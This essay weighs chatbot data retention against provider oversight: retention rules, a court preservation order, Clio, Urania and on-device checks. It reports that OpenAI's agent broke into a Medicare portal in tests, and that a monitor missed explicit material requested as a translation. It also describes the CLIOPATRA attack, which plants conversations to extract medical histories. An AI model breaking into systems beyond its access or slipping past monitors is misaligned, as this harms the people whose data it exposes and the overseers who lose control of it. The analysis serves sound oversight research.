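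Google says it needs the two months to respond to users, process feedback and protect itself, its users and the public. HotHardware's *Google Responds To Privacy Concern Backlash About Gemini AI Data Collection* quoted Google's 2025 assurance that nobody reviewed chats from users who had switched the setting off. Google didn't repeat it in the new notice.

Safety is a reason to keep records for the longer period. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had broken into the Medicare portal, and Anthropic took three to four months to discover the earliest of its incidents. Those records came from the companies' own tests, but if the companies took as long to notice harm in customers' chats, records kept for only 72 hours would already be gone. Keeping records for two months would have been just long enough for the Medicare case.

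An organisation's account can have stricter terms on training but still give the organisation little control over deletion. Stony Brook University's *Understanding Gemini Chat Retention* (2026) tells staff and students that their Gemini chats remain for 18 months and that nobody can delete individual chats. A clinic with such an account would have trouble erasing one patient's data on request.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider processes each request but stores neither the request nor the reply. The provider keeps no copy of the patient's message, but it also has no records with which to investigate a complaint or notice that the same error affects many customers. The clinic's log becomes the only record of what the model did. A provider might reasonably refuse such contracts for its most capable models, since it can't detect misuse that builds up over weeks without keeping requests.

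### Duties to keep and duties to delete

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties, and they may not cover the clinic's tool.

Under the GDPR, however, an organisation may collect personal data only for a specified purpose and may not reuse them for an incompatible one. It may keep them in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires, though the regulation doesn't set a number of days. Checking old messages for dangerous drafts seems close to the purpose for which the patient wrote, but training a general-purpose model on them does not.

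The two laws conflict less than they seem to. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law provides otherwise. The Act requires a log of events that help people identify risks, but the log need not include the text of every message. The clinic could log the time, the software version, the parts of the record that the model received, and whether the nurse changed the draft. It could keep those entries for a year and delete the tool's copy of the text after a month.

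For the ibuprofen draft, such a log would be enough to reveal a missing medication list without anyone having to read what the patient wrote. But the managers can only log details they expect to matter. To investigate a new kind of fault, they may need the text, which they may already have deleted.

### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can also override a company's promise to delete chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and argued that users' chats might contain evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its promises to users, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June.

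The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and most business access. It left out the Enterprise and Edu versions of ChatGPT and customers with zero-retention contracts.

OpenAI's general duty to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October. The chats it had already saved remained available for the lawsuit, and it had to keep saving chats from accounts that the news publishers had identified. Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Some people may still be recognisable from the remaining text.

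The episode strengthens the argument for storing less. Users who had deleted their chats were not parties to the court case and had little say in it, and only chats that had never been stored were completely protected.

### How Clio works

A provider can learn from conversations without having its staff read them. Anthropic built a system for this, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe. (Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights.) Suppose a user of Claude writes that she is 58, lives in a named village, takes a blood thinner and wants to know about ibuprofen. Clio would process her conversation as follows:

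1. A model reads the conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wants, with instructions to leave out private details. The answer might be "asks whether a painkiller is safe with a prescribed drug".
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. The software discards any group that has too few conversations or too few accounts.
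4. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes every group whose description still contains private information.

Analysts see the title, description and size of each group, with the groups arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

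To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio sorted them into broad categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations stray from their topic more than artificial ones do, so Clio is probably somewhat less accurate on them.

A privacy audit of a run on 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. The audit also counted details about a small village or a 15-person business as private. But the strength of this result depends more on the number of groups than on the number of conversations. If each group held 50 conversations, the run produced at most 100 groups, and finding none with private information would show only that fewer than about 3% of groups leak it.

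Others use simpler methods. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, automatic filters removed phone numbers, email addresses and similar details before the researchers received the data. The researchers then used classifiers to read the conversations, and published only figures that covered more than 200 users.

Anthropic relaxes Clio's privacy protections when it looks for misuse. It promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that employees get no access to raw conversations when they study general patterns. But in safety work, it drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to accounts. They found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of the individual conversations broke the rules.

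These runs also exposed errors in Anthropic's other monitors, which had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics. The monitors also often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. Finding such patterns by hand would have required reading many private chats.

Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with zero-retention contracts from its safety runs, so a clinic with such a contract gets more privacy but less of this protection.

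### Outside researchers and errors nobody can see

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers received only aggregated results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the Stanford group found people delegating consequential tasks to Claude in over half of the conversations, more than earlier research had suggested. Anthropic could ask for changes to protect privacy, confidential information, accuracy or its safeguards, but it could not block a finding because it was unflattering.

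Anthropic concedes that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations behind a result. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading groups on real Claude traffic. One cause, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), is that a model told to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however small, unless it is allowed to answer that there is none. The model's descriptions also tend to reflect the worst interpretation of a conversation. A regulator who counted dangerous medical replies this way could badly overestimate their number.

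Subtraction can also reveal small counts that a system hides. In Anthropic's example, 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, and the system hides the remaining category because it is too small. Anyone can still work out that one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy violation only if it leads to information about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

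### The dispute over Clio's protections

Before the release, privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users from the groups. They identified nobody, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users in a group.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio, using artificial medical chats mixed with real public ones. An attacker who could add conversations to the data, and who knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats. When the attack gave an answer, it was almost always right. The model that checks descriptions for private information failed to detect major leaks.

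Anthropic thinks such an attack is impractical on the live system because an attacker would not know which weeks or questions a study would cover. The planted conversations would also have to be picked at random from a huge volume of traffic and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues answer that outside researchers, or people who know them, may learn a study's design beforehand, and that attackers already send AI services very large numbers of automated messages. Their results partly support Anthropic, because fewer chats were vulnerable when the total was large. The Imperial College test could not show whether the attack is practical, because its participants worked only from the published groups and could not plant conversations.

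### Formal guarantees

Clio's protections depend on models following instructions. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system from Google that relies instead on the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. (Peter Kairouz of Google worked on both *Urania* and the attack on Clio.)

Urania also groups similar conversations, but it adds random noise when it places the groups and when it counts their members. For a sample of conversations in each group, a model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model writes the description from the most frequent keywords alone. The second model never receives the conversations, so a patient's phone number can't reach it.

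The noise makes the results less detailed. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on public chats and measured what share of the topics found by a version without privacy protection also appeared in Urania's results. The share was 72% with the weakest protection and 8% with the strongest, as the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting gave fairly weak protection, because its separate values of ε add up to 5, which means one conversation could make a given result up to e⁵, or about 148, times more probable. Another model compared the two systems' descriptions and rated Urania's better in 62% to 70% of cases, but it gave both systems very low marks.

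Google has since used Urania with a far stricter privacy limit. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied how people make and edit images with Gemini, without looking at any images or prompts. They sorted 2.1 million conversations into roughly 800 groups with a total ε of at most 0.04, so one conversation could change the probability of any result by only about 4%. The stricter limit was probably feasible because the same amount of noise matters less in a larger count, and these groups averaged about 2,600 conversations, compared with a target of about 150 in the earlier test.

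*Urania* treats each conversation as one record, so its privacy guarantee is weaker for anyone who contributes several, as with VaultGemma. If the Gemini study counted records the same way, contributing 30 conversations would raise a person's ε to 1.2. Liu and colleagues leave protection for a person's whole set of conversations to future work.

### What aggregation misses

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare events, such as a single example of extreme misuse. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous reply about blood thinners, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25. The system would probably put these with thousands of harmless questions about back pain, because it groups conversations by subject and the dangerous replies share a subject with the safe ones. If the 25 did form their own group, the system would discard them if it required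 at least 50 conversations per group.

An analyst could separate the dangerous replies from the safe ones by asking a better question, such as whether the reply recommends a drug that interacts with one the user takes. But someone has to think of that question first, and the minimum group size could still hide the answer.

Formal privacy guarantees make this limit exact. Suppose an alarm would go off by chance 1% of the time. With ε at 0.04, adding one conversation in which a reply leads to someone's death could raise that to at most about 1.04%, plus the small allowance δ. A system that reliably reported a single fatal conversation would therefore break its privacy guarantee, and better software can't remove this conflict. Aggregates can show an overseer how common a known problem is, but detecting a single serious case requires checking individual conversations.

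### Assistants that the provider cannot read

Some assistants never send conversations to the provider. For example, the clinic could run an open-weight model on its own computer. The clinic would then have to maintain that computer itself, and it could not use the leading closed models.

Other assistants run on the provider's servers inside hardware enclaves. Apple has used a related design, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone, and Meta announced one for WhatsApp in 2025. The user's device encrypts the request so that only servers running approved software can open it, and those servers delete it after replying. Apple publishes the software so that outsiders can check what it does. This gives users stronger protection than a contract, because the operator would have to break the hardware or change the published software to read a request. But researchers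 have broken enclaves, including in the TEE.fail attack.

A provider that can't read conversations can't discover that its model gives dangerous advice, or that someone is using it to plan an attack. It could run an automatic monitor inside the enclave that releases only an alert or a count. Users would need to know exactly what the monitor may release, since a monitor that can send out the whole conversation would give the provider the access the design was meant to prevent.

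### The two cases and the compromises between them

People tell chatbots things they haven't told their families. If they expect a stranger to read their conversations, some will leave out relevant details, such as that they take a blood thinner, and get worse replies. Stored conversations can also reach people the user never considered, such as a litigant, a hacker or a future owner of the company. These problems can arise even when the provider has good intentions.

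The argument for oversight is that some people can't protect themselves by adjusting a setting. The patient who follows wrong advice doesn't know it is wrong, and the victims of a fraud never agreed to the privacy terms that cover the fraudster's conversations. Complaints reveal only the harm that somebody noticed and traced to the model. A rule that nobody may ever read conversations would be hard to defend, and so would one that lets staff browse them at will.

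The clinic can avoid much of the conflict by checking messages where they already are. Its managers have a legitimate reason to review drafts, and the interaction table can run on the clinic's own computer. Software there can also remove identifying details before a request leaves the building. *Whistledown* (McMurray and Tirmazi, 2025), a whitepaper from a company that develops such software, describes replacing names and other identifiers with substitutes on the user's device or an organisation's own server. It calls the protection "best-effort". The clinic could replace a patient's name with "Patient A", but hiding or altering her medication list would make the draft dangerous.

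Checks that run on a user's own device work less well against deliberate misuse, because the user may be able to disable them. They can also be used to report on the user. Apple announced in 2021 that iPhones would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them. It dropped the plan the next year after critics warned that governments could demand searches for other material.

If staff read only the conversations that an automated monitor flags, most conversations stay unread. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations a day, ten of them seriously harmful, and the monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. Staff would read about 1,009 conversations a day and find nine harmful ones. If they read 1,009 at random each day, they would find one harmful conversation about every 100 days. But with the monitor, about 1,000 people a day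 would have a stranger read their harmless conversations, and people who discuss illness, sex or violence would probably be flagged more often. Staff could reduce the intrusion by reading only the flagged passage first and recording a reason before they open the rest.

Keeping conversations only briefly limits what a court or a hacker can obtain, but it also leaves less time to discover harm. A provider could delete ordinary conversations after 30 days and keep flagged ones longer, but it would still lose the record of any harm that nobody recognised in time. The clinic can keep its own log and send the provider the few examples needed to investigate a fault, after removing the patient's identifying details.

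Independent reviewers would address a different worry, that the company alone decides what to look for and what to report. A reviewer bound to confidentiality could examine a random sample of the alerts, check some conversations the monitor hadn't flagged, and publish the error rates. This would still let another stranger read people's chats, so the sample should be small and users should know about it. Anthropic's pilot didn't go this far. The outside researchers could ask their own questions, but they saw only groups that Anthropic's staff had checked first, and they couldn't open the conversations behind a surprising answer to verify it.
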